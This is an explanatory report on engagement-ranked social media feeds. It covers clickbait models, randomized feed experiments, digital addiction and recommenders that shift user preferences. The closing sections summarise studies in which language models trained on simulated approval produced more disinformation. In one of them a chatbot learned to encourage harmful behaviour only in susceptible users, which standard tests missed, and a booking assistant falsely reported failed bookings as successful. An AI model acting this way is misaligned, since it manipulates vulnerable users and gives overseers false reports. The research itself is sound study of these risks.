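Parties and publishers also had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and it had an interest in getting the change reversed. A report by the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns had gained ground, but Nieman Lab, which covered the report about fourteen months after the change, noted that they might have done so anyway. In an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook argued that one platform's ranking could not explain wider polarization, since polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking. That is a fair reply to people who blame Facebook for society's divisions, but it does not address the narrower claim that some parties changed their posts to suit the formula. That claim is credible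 because the parties admitted to something unflattering.

Some of the change in supply may have come from creators posting less. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) used posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The political share of these posts rose sharply after the 2018 change, mainly because there were fewer non-political ones. Zaman, Couto and Garimella attribute this to Facebook making non-political posts less visible. But they counted what pages and groups published, not what the feed showed, so the drop may mean that some non-political pages posted less or stopped posting. That would have made the supply more political even if no individual page became more political.

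Other creators hardly respond to the ranking. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations. When Facebook made news less prominent, reactions to these posts fell substantially, but the number of posts did not. News organizations write the stories for their own sites anyway, and posting a link takes almost no effort, so they had little reason to stop.

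### A contest between two creators

It is possible to work out what creators would do if they all responded perfectly to the ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, x, and its amount of clickbait, y, which stands for any trick that raises engagement but annoys viewers. In a simple version with one kind of viewer,

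engagement = x + y

viewer's gain = 1 + x − y

creator's cost = x + γy

Here γ < 1 is the cost of clickbait relative to quality. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those that wouldn't make the viewer worse off, because the viewer would refuse the others. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator.

Suppose there are two creators and adding clickbait takes no effort, so γ is zero. A creator who puts no effort into quality can raise y, the amount of clickbait, to 1 before viewers refuse the item. Each further unit of clickbait needs a unit of quality to offset it. An item of quality x will therefore carry 1 + x of clickbait, and the creator with the higher quality wins.

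Neither creator can settle on a fixed x, because the other would spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each picks x at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For example, a creator who picks 0.6 wins 60% of the time and spends 0.6, so no choice is better than any other. The winning item has the larger of two random values of x, which is two-thirds on average.

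The model gives these average results for three ways of choosing an item:

| What the platform shows | Quality | Clickbait | Viewer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item with the highest engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| The item with the highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| An item at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Competition for engagement improves quality in this case. Creators have no reason to make an effort if the platform picks them at random, but when they compete for engagement, their items are as good as they would be if the platform could rank by quality itself. However, they also add clickbait until the viewer gains nothing, so the viewer would be better off with random items. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform also reduced the user's gain to zero by maximizing session length, whereas here the creators do so and the platform only has to rank by engagement.

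If clickbait takes more effort to make, with γ rising from 0 to 0.1, the average quality of the winning item falls from 0.67 to about 0.52, because creators must put some of their effort into clickbait to stay competitive. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to exploit them. In this example, however, the viewer gains almost nothing either way. Adding rivals also lowers quality. With ten creators and γ at 0, the winner's average quality is 0.53 under the model's formulas, because each creator has a smaller chance of winning and puts in less effort.

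The results also depend on how much viewers differ. If there are two kinds of viewer with fairly similar tolerance for clickbait, ranking by engagement can leave viewers better off on average than showing them items at random, presumably because an item just good enough for the less tolerant viewers is better than the others require. If there are many kinds with very different tolerance, each creator aims at one small group and invests little in quality. Ranking by quality can then produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, so even a platform that cares only about engagement might do better to rank by quality.

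The model predicts that better items will carry more clickbait, because viewers will put up with more of it when the item is good. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against survey data on tweets, measuring clickbait by how angry readers thought a tweet was and quality by its likes. The two were weakly correlated (0.13) in Twitter's ranked feed. This is poor evidence for the prediction, because people may like a tweet for its anger rather than its quality. The model also assumes that viewers always refuse an item that would leave them worse off, but clickbait often works because people find out that it wasn't worth their time only after they have clicked.

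### Language models trained to win an audience

People do not have to write the variations. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. For each article in the training set, the model wrote competing posts, and twenty simulated readers, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write posts like the majority's choice. In one version of the method, the model also learned to predict the reasons the readers gave. These are the results for that version, on articles the models had not trained on:

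| Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Disinformation before training | Disinformation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% of posts | 4.79% of posts |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% of posts | 5.53% of posts |

Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts, although it was instructed to remain truthful. One post raised the reported death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. The training data contained only the simulated readers' choices and comments. Disinformation may have increased because these readers preferred vivid, specific posts and had no way to check them against the article.

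El and Zou emphasize the 188.6% relative increase in Qwen's disinformation, but Llama's disinformation fell by 29% under the same training. Across all their tests, which also covered sales pitches and election messages, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Most of the increases were modest. For example, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

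The readers' preferences may not match those of real people. In the only human test, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. El and Zou did not test the social media posts on people. Their experiment shows that a search for approval can produce falsehoods that nobody requested, but not how often this would happen on a real feed.

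### AI-generated music on Deezer

Cheaply generated content may still find only a small audience. According to A Journal of Musical Things' *Deezer says that 50% of new music being uploaded is AI* (2026), the French music-streaming company Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of its new music, up from about 10,000 a day in January 2025. When the number was 75,000, ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* reported that these tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically automated plays meant to collect royalties. At the 85% rate, real listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

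The gap has other causes besides any lack of demand for AI-generated music. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, as ChannelNews notes, so few listeners come across them. The comparison is also uneven, because uploads are all new while streams include decades of familiar songs. New tracks by unknown human musicians presumably get few plays too. Many uploaders may not be trying to please listeners, since bots will play a track whether or not it is good. Deezer told Music In Africa that fraud was the main motive for most of the uploads (*AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, 2025).

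The figures do show that upload counts are a poor measure of how much attention AI-generated content gets, and that this attention depends heavily on whether a platform recommends the content. If only one AI track in 10,000 could hold listeners as well as a popular song, Deezer would still receive about nine such tracks a day. A ranking system that tried out new uploads could find them, and uploaders could then generate thousands more like them. Deezer largely prevents this search by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations.

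## What happens when the ranking is changed in experiments

Some Polish parties blamed Facebook's formula for the tone of their posts, but losing power might have made a party just as negative. Similar doubts arise whenever researchers compare feeds or people that already differ. Randomized experiments avoid this problem because they assign feeds at random, as A/B tests do, so they provide the best evidence of how engagement ranking affects users. They are scarce because, as *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) points out, they generally need help from platforms, which rarely give it.

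Like a platform's own A/B tests, these experiments can miss effects that take longer than a few weeks or spread between users. Creators also keep making posts for everyone else's feed, which is still ranked by engagement. Suppose 5% of posts would be angry if no platform ranked by engagement, and ranking doubles the share of angry posts that people see. Over several years, creators notice this and make more angry posts, until they are 10% of all posts. Chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first, are now 10% angry, and ranked feeds are 20% angry. An experiment that switches ranking off for a thousand people will find that ranking doubles the share of angry posts, from 10% to 20%, when its full effect was to quadruple it from 5%.

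### How researchers change a feed

The simplest change is to switch the ranking off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, and measured their attitudes for up to three months. In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like Indian platform, Kalra (2025) replaced some users' ranked feeds with randomly chosen posts.

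X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Because 76% had used the ranked feed before the study and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

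A browser extension can edit the page a user sees without changing the platform's own ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a language model checked political posts on X for eight kinds of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as opposition to bipartisanship, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds changed only for the last seven. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and hid rude or disrespectful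 text from a random group of them for six weeks.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, describes an audit that did not change anyone's feed. In February 2023, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about these tweets, shown in random order, so that each user's two feeds could be compared.

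### Time and clicks

Engagement ranking increases engagement. Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. In Kalra's experiment, showing people random posts cut use by 35%. Random posts remove all personalization, so a platform that still personalized its feed but ranked for something other than engagement would probably lose less. On X, an engagement index rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched ranking on and fell by 0.06 among those who switched it off, though the fall could be chance.

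Toxic posts seem to account for some of the extra engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid them, removing 7% of the text items people would have seen, and time on Facebook in the browser fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. People also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. But they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one company hides toxic posts, it can therefore expect to lose some business to rivals, so it has less reason to hide them than it would if every platform had to.

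Hiding posts might also reduce use because it worsens a feed the software had optimized. The researchers addressed this possibility with a survey experiment on 4,120 people, showing some of them more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. Curiosity about a quarrel is a reasonable explanation.

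Partisan hostility on X had less effect on engagement. Piccardi and colleagues cut one group's exposure to hostile political posts by 91% and found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, however, this group spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The experiment lasted a week, which is a short time to detect an effect as small as the one on Facebook.

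Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones, while political posts as a whole got more than other posts. X's ranking may therefore spread partisan hostility largely because it spreads political posts in general.

### Hostile posts in the feed

Milli's audit gives the most detailed comparison of what ranking selects. Users judged that the ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The chronological tweets all came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so those choices do not explain the difference. However, ranking had probably influenced some of the choices by showing people accounts they then followed.

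On Facebook too, chronological feeds contained less uncivil language than ranked ones. But on both Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking in 2020 was reducing both. On X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found that political posts were instead more common in ranked feeds (50%) than in chronological ones (47%). The ranked feeds also had fewer posts from news organizations (11% against 27%) and more from political activists (27% against 21.5%). The pursuit of engagement alone cannot explain these differences between platforms, and the rest of each company's ranking formula probably matters a good deal.

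In the Indian experiment, exposure to hateful content about minorities fell by 27% when people were shown random posts, but their total use fell by 35%. If the 27% is a fall in the number of such posts people saw, the posts' share of everything they saw rose by about 12% (0.73 / 0.65 = 1.12). People would then have seen less hatred only because they used the app less. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, so the demand for this material did not come from the ranking alone.

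People seem to pick up hostility from their feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from some participants' feeds, but never hid anything the participants wrote themselves. The people with filtered feeds wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. If a platform hid toxic posts from everybody, users would also see less toxicity because other users would write less of it. The experiment cannot measure this additional effect because the participants' friends still had their usual feeds.

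### What users say they want

Milli's participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's ranking selected to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations, and politics was also where the ranking selected the most anger. The slight overall preference suggests that ranking doesn't only exploit people's weaknesses, because if it did, they should dislike what it selects when they stop to think about it.

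Milli and colleagues then took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a third feed from the ten that person valued most. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less hostile to either political side than those in the ranked feed. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. People may endorse some of their biases on reflection. By contrast, Agan and colleagues found that racial bias in Facebook's News Feed was weaker when they ranked posts by what users said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally valued tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed had much less hostility without favouring the reader's side more. However, the twenty or so tweets available may have included few civil ones from political opponents.

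Whether people want to read toxic posts depends on the kind of toxicity. In a survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they would want more money to read others like it. They found a profane post more entertaining than its neutral version and did not ask for more money to read similar posts. An engagement measure that counts opened comments would not distinguish hateful posts from profane ones.

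A platform may be able to reduce hostility without making its feed less enjoyable. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports a study that used Bluesky, a rival of X. Compared with engagement ranking, both a chronological feed and one designed to diversify how extreme the posts were exposed people to less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience. However, the experiments on Facebook and in India suggest that people would spend less time on a platform that made such a change, even if they still enjoyed it.

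### Political attitudes

In the first large experiment, chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or on affective polarization, meaning dislike of people in the opposing party. This is strong evidence against the claim that switching off the ranking for a few months would calm people down.

Piccardi and colleagues made a more targeted change, to how many hostile posts people saw, and did find an effect on affective polarization. They asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. After a week with fewer hostile posts, people were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and after a week with more, they were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have taken about three years to cool by that much. Anger and sadness, measured during use,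 also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these effects had gone by the day after the study.

Hostile posts normally made up 10.6% of participants' feeds, so a 91% cut removed nearly one post in ten, while the other group's 23% increase added only about one in forty. The effects were similar, which may mean that even a few extra hostile posts are enough to matter. But each estimate has a margin of error of about two degrees, so the true effects could be quite different from each other.

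Gauthier and colleagues found a result that may explain why the experiment with Meta found none. These are the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers for the political outcomes meaning a shift towards the view named:

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
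| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching ranking on moved people's opinions towards conservative positions, but switching it off did not move them back. Three times as many people began on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample does not explain the second result. The researchers suggest that people keep following accounts the ranking introduced them to, and so still see those accounts after turning it off. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and 60% more of the posts they would have seen in a chronological feed after the study came from conservative accounts.

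If the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram, an experiment that only switched ranking off would find no effect on attitudes, even if switching it on had originally had a large one. This is plausible but untested, because the experiment with Meta had no group that switched ranking on. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were also older and better educated than other users. The result held after adjustment for such differences, but they may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control.

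The shift also seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, and may be specific to X in 2023, when its ranking favoured conservative posts. The result shows that a ranked feed can change opinions on current issues, but not that the feed found a weakness in these users, since people also change their minds when they hear arguments they find convincing.

### Habit and self-control

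The feed experiments compare one kind of feed with another, so they cannot measure how much of people's total use is unwanted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure this in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They define addiction as habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

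To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day than the comparison group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests habit formation, because use should have returned to normal if the payments alone had reduced it.

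To detect self-control problems, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. In this group, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end, which suggests self-control problems because a person who always does what she planned has no reason to restrict herself. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits.

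The long-run effect of poor self-control should be larger than 22 minutes a day, because overuse one evening builds a habit that increases use the next. The 56-minute cut led to later cuts of 19 and then 12 minutes. If these kept shrinking at the same rate, they would add up to about 52 minutes, nearly doubling the original cut. A lasting cut of 22 minutes would, as a rough estimate, grow by the same proportion to about 42. The study's full model gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

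This growth did not appear in the experiment. If old habits were fading, the effect of the limits should have increased over the twelve weeks, but it declined slightly. Allcott and colleagues say this is consistent with some loss of motivation, which could have hidden the fading of habits. Only the 22 minutes were therefore measured, and the other 26 depend on the model. The study also took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread so widely. Because it did not vary the ranking, it cannot show how much of the 31% is due to feeds.

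Some economists doubt that demand for limits reveals poor self-control. Carrera and colleagues showed that people may accept limits by mistake or to please the experimenters. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used them most also showed more signs of self-control problems on other measures. A separate estimate, based on how people valued an offer of payment for cutting down, implied even larger self-control problems. This evidence is a good reply to the concern about mistakes, but it is less convincing about the wish to please, because the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal.

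Social media would not be harmful on balance even if a third of all use were unwanted. In a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the same researchers estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. Overuse also varies widely from person to person. In their model, poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

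The brief distinguishes addictive features, which make people want to restrict their future use, from entertaining ones, which make them want to allow themselves more. Both increase time spent, so an ordinary A/B test cannot separate them. An experiment could separate them by letting people with ranked feeds and people with chronological feeds set their own time limits. If those with ranked feeds set much tighter limits relative to their use, that would suggest that ranking increases unwanted use.

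### Users who wish the platform did not exist

A person with perfect self-control can still use a platform unwillingly if everyone she knows is there. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap. They tested for it with more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked what payment each student would require to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then drew an offer at random, which a student could receive only if it met her price. This makes it best to answer honestly. If her true price is $55 and she says $80, she may miss an offer of $70 that she would have liked. If she says $30, she may have to quit for $40. Later questions asked about quitting when other participants at the university were also asked to quit, and about a shutdown for all of them, herself included. These are the average values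 that current users put on four weeks of each platform:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student quits | $55 | $47 |
| The student quits and others are asked to as well | $39 | $37 |
| Every participant at the university quits | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay to have the platform shut down. The first and last rows show what keeps people on it. The average TikTok user values being on TikTok $55 more than being the only one off it, but values a campus where nobody uses it $24 more than being on it. Being the only one off is therefore $79 worse than a campus without TikTok. A company that saw only the $55 would conclude that its users valued the product highly. Among people who didn't use TikTok, 83% would also have paid something for a shutdown.

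For comparison, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side. Among users who wanted a platform shut down, 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out, but only 40% on TikTok did, where posts matter less as news about friends. Some of the rest mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

The estimated share of users who are trapped depends on the question asked. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users gave the platform a negative value, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. On Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%, so the payment measure does not always give the higher figure. A month's break for a whole campus is different from a world where the app never existed, and some students might welcome the break before exams. Others might pay to close other people's accounts because they disapprove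 of TikTok rather than because it makes them worse off. Students also live unusually close to the people they would miss out on, so the trap may be weaker for older adults.

*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) presents an alternative explanation to addiction, in which a platform can keep people by making it worse to leave than to stay. The two problems need different remedies. A time limit helps someone who can't stop scrolling, but a student who stays on the platform for fear of missing out will miss more because of it. The two problems can also occur together. Allcott and colleagues point out that one person's overuse can make it harder for friends to stay away, and the friends may then form habits of their own.

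## Whether feeds learn to change their users

The experiment on X found that switching on a ranked feed could change people's opinions, though that change need not have increased engagement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that a system rewarded for clicks will learn to change its users, because some people are easier to get clicks from than others. If he is right, an automated search can create weaknesses in people as well as find them.

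### Russell's argument

A feed gets more clicks when it correctly predicts what a user will click on. It can improve its predictions by learning more about her or by making her more predictable. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a feed can get more clicks by making its users more extreme. In his BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in Computing's *Social media*, he said that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind.

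The argument that feeds learn to change their users holds only if the system's objective counts clicks that come long after a recommendation, its recommendations change what people later respond to, and its data are good enough to reveal that effect.

Suppose a feed will show the woman at the bus stop one video today and one tomorrow, each about either crafts or an angry political quarrel. She has a 50% chance of liking a craft video and a 30% chance of liking a political one. But a political video today would draw her into the quarrel and raise her chance of liking another tomorrow to 80%.

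| Today | Tomorrow | Expected likes |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | Craft | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Craft | Political | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Political | Craft | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Political | Political | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A myopic ranker, which counts only the next response, picks the craft video today because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and does the same tomorrow. A far-sighted ranker adds up the expected likes from both days and starts with the political video. If that video raised tomorrow's chance only to 0.6, two political videos would bring 0.9 expected likes, against 1 from two craft videos, and both rankers would choose crafts. Over ten days, however, the far-sighted ranker would choose political videos even with this smaller shift, because they would bring 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7 expected likes, against 5 from craft videos.

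### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) offers terms for this difference. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's results, and hidden if the system's training would not lead it to that behaviour. In the example, the incentive to show the political video first is present for both rankers but hidden from the myopic one.

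Krueger and colleagues tested whether such incentives stay hidden. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, much like the political video. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary ones nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Those that happened to cooperate collected the delayed points, so they scored well and the method copied them.

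In a simulated news service, the same outer selection made predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection speeds it up. The mix of users also changed, because those who disliked what they saw came back less often. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user. A service can therefore make its audience more predictable by losing the users it predicts badly, even if nobody's interests change.

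### Simulated manipulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users. Under the simulation's rules, partisan users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own. This rule was a simplified version of what experiments had found in real social media users.

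With left-wing users, the algorithm tested their responses to left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the sequence. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, in the second quarter, and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing seven right-wing articles to provoke that user would lose about 2.1 clicks compared with showing left-wing ones. The simulation capped the chance of a click at 75%, so the provocation could gain at most 5.25 clicks over the last 15 articles.

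Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. The algorithm could not polarize centrists and simply gave them what they already liked, which supports Kasirzadeh and Evans's interpretation. But a crude rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as many clicks. This suggests that deliberate tampering gained few clicks here, though the random articles would have polarized some users by chance. The researchers find it worrying that the algorithm kept learning to polarize people even when this was hardly necessary.

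*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and far-sighted rankers using simulated users. These users chose more predictably when they had certain preferences, which created an incentive for rankers to shift them toward those preferences. The researchers scored recommendations by the engagement they produced and by how well they suited users' initial preferences.

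| Ranker | Engagement | Value by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted ranker got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that its recommendations suited them. Judged by the users' original preferences, those recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic ranker shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty discouraged recommendations that would suit users poorly under their initial preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. It would also discourage some welcome changes, such as a new interest in local politics.

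All three simulations contain users whose preferences a recommender can shift profitably. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where the far-sighted ranker would act on the incentive and that real settings may differ.

### Feeds in use

Most feeds that companies have described rank by predicted immediate responses, so they do not meet the first requirement. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer Kuaishou recommender that applies reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback, but that alone does not make it optimize for anything beyond the current session.

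Learning to change users would also take a lot of data, because a user may see thousands of posts in a month while her tastes change for reasons unrelated to any of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study of Meta's chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that very long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to model than immediate reactions.

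A/B tests may restore part of the incentive to change users. A test usually keeps each person on one version throughout, so a version that makes people more predictable in the first week benefits in the second. Staff then adopt the winner, much as population-based training selected among learners in Krueger's simulations. The pressure is probably much weaker, because a company compares a few versions at a time and most tests end within two weeks, whereas population-based training selects among many learners over and over. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, but they found that moving learners between copies of the environment largely removed the incentive in their simple experiments, since a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier actions. A platform could do the equivalent by reassigning users to different versions every day. But this remedy did not work well in the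 simulated news service, and it would hide benefits that appear slowly, like those of Facebook's notification filter.

Retraining can make drift worse even if the feed has no incentive to cause it, through the feedback loop that Lerman describes. If a feed happens to make people angrier, it will next be retrained on the behavior of those angrier people.

### Radicalization on YouTube

Researchers have looked for this kind of drift mostly on YouTube. In 2020 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analyzed more than 72 million comments under political videos and found that many people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. This fits a gradual move towards extremism, but comments do not show whether recommendations caused it.

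Later studies mostly found a smaller role for recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the far-right videos people watched largely reflected tastes they also showed elsewhere on the web. In 2023 Annie Chen and colleagues reported that viewers of extremist channels mostly subscribed to them already or arrived through links from other sites, and that many had previously expressed strong racial or gender resentment. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, before Chen's team collected its data, so the earlier system may have behaved differently. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a video site resembling YouTube. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little detectable effect on their opinions. However, the experiments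 were short, and Russell's argument concerns changes that could take months.

Even clear evidence of radicalization would not show that the software had learned to radicalize people. Critics of Russell's claim point out that extreme political content gets clicks immediately, so a myopic ranker would promote it too. If the woman in the worked example started with a 55% chance of liking the political video, both rankers would show it first and change her preferences. To tell the rankers apart, a researcher would have to check what the system would have learned if its recommendations did not affect preferences, which is easy in a simulation but very hard on a real platform.

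A feed can also fill with angry posts because its software misreads users' current reactions, even if what they want hasn't changed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. A 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, stated that nobody had yet measured how much people's preferences are manipulated in practice. Russell's argument identifies a real incentive for feeds to change their users, but the evidence that existing feeds have learned to do so is weak.

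### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

The nearest direct demonstration involves chatbots, which companies train partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the fact that people can be misled as a fundamental limitation of this method, because a model can then earn approval for bad answers. Paid raters usually give the model little or no information about themselves, but a user who taps thumbs-up after a personal conversation has often told it a good deal about herself.

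Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that users had rated highly. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The chatbot had been through safety training and gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage users to give in.

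The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. Background text portrayed the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It did the same when the text did not call anyone gullible. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with susceptible users, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this chatbot from the original.

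Each of these conversations was a single exchange, so the chatbot had no later reward to plan for. It learned which users were already susceptible but did not make anyone more so, which differs from what Russell describes. In another setting, closer to his argument, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not clearly increase, perhaps because the training was unstable.

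Some remedies produced subtler problems. A booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped making these false claims but began talking users out of their trips.

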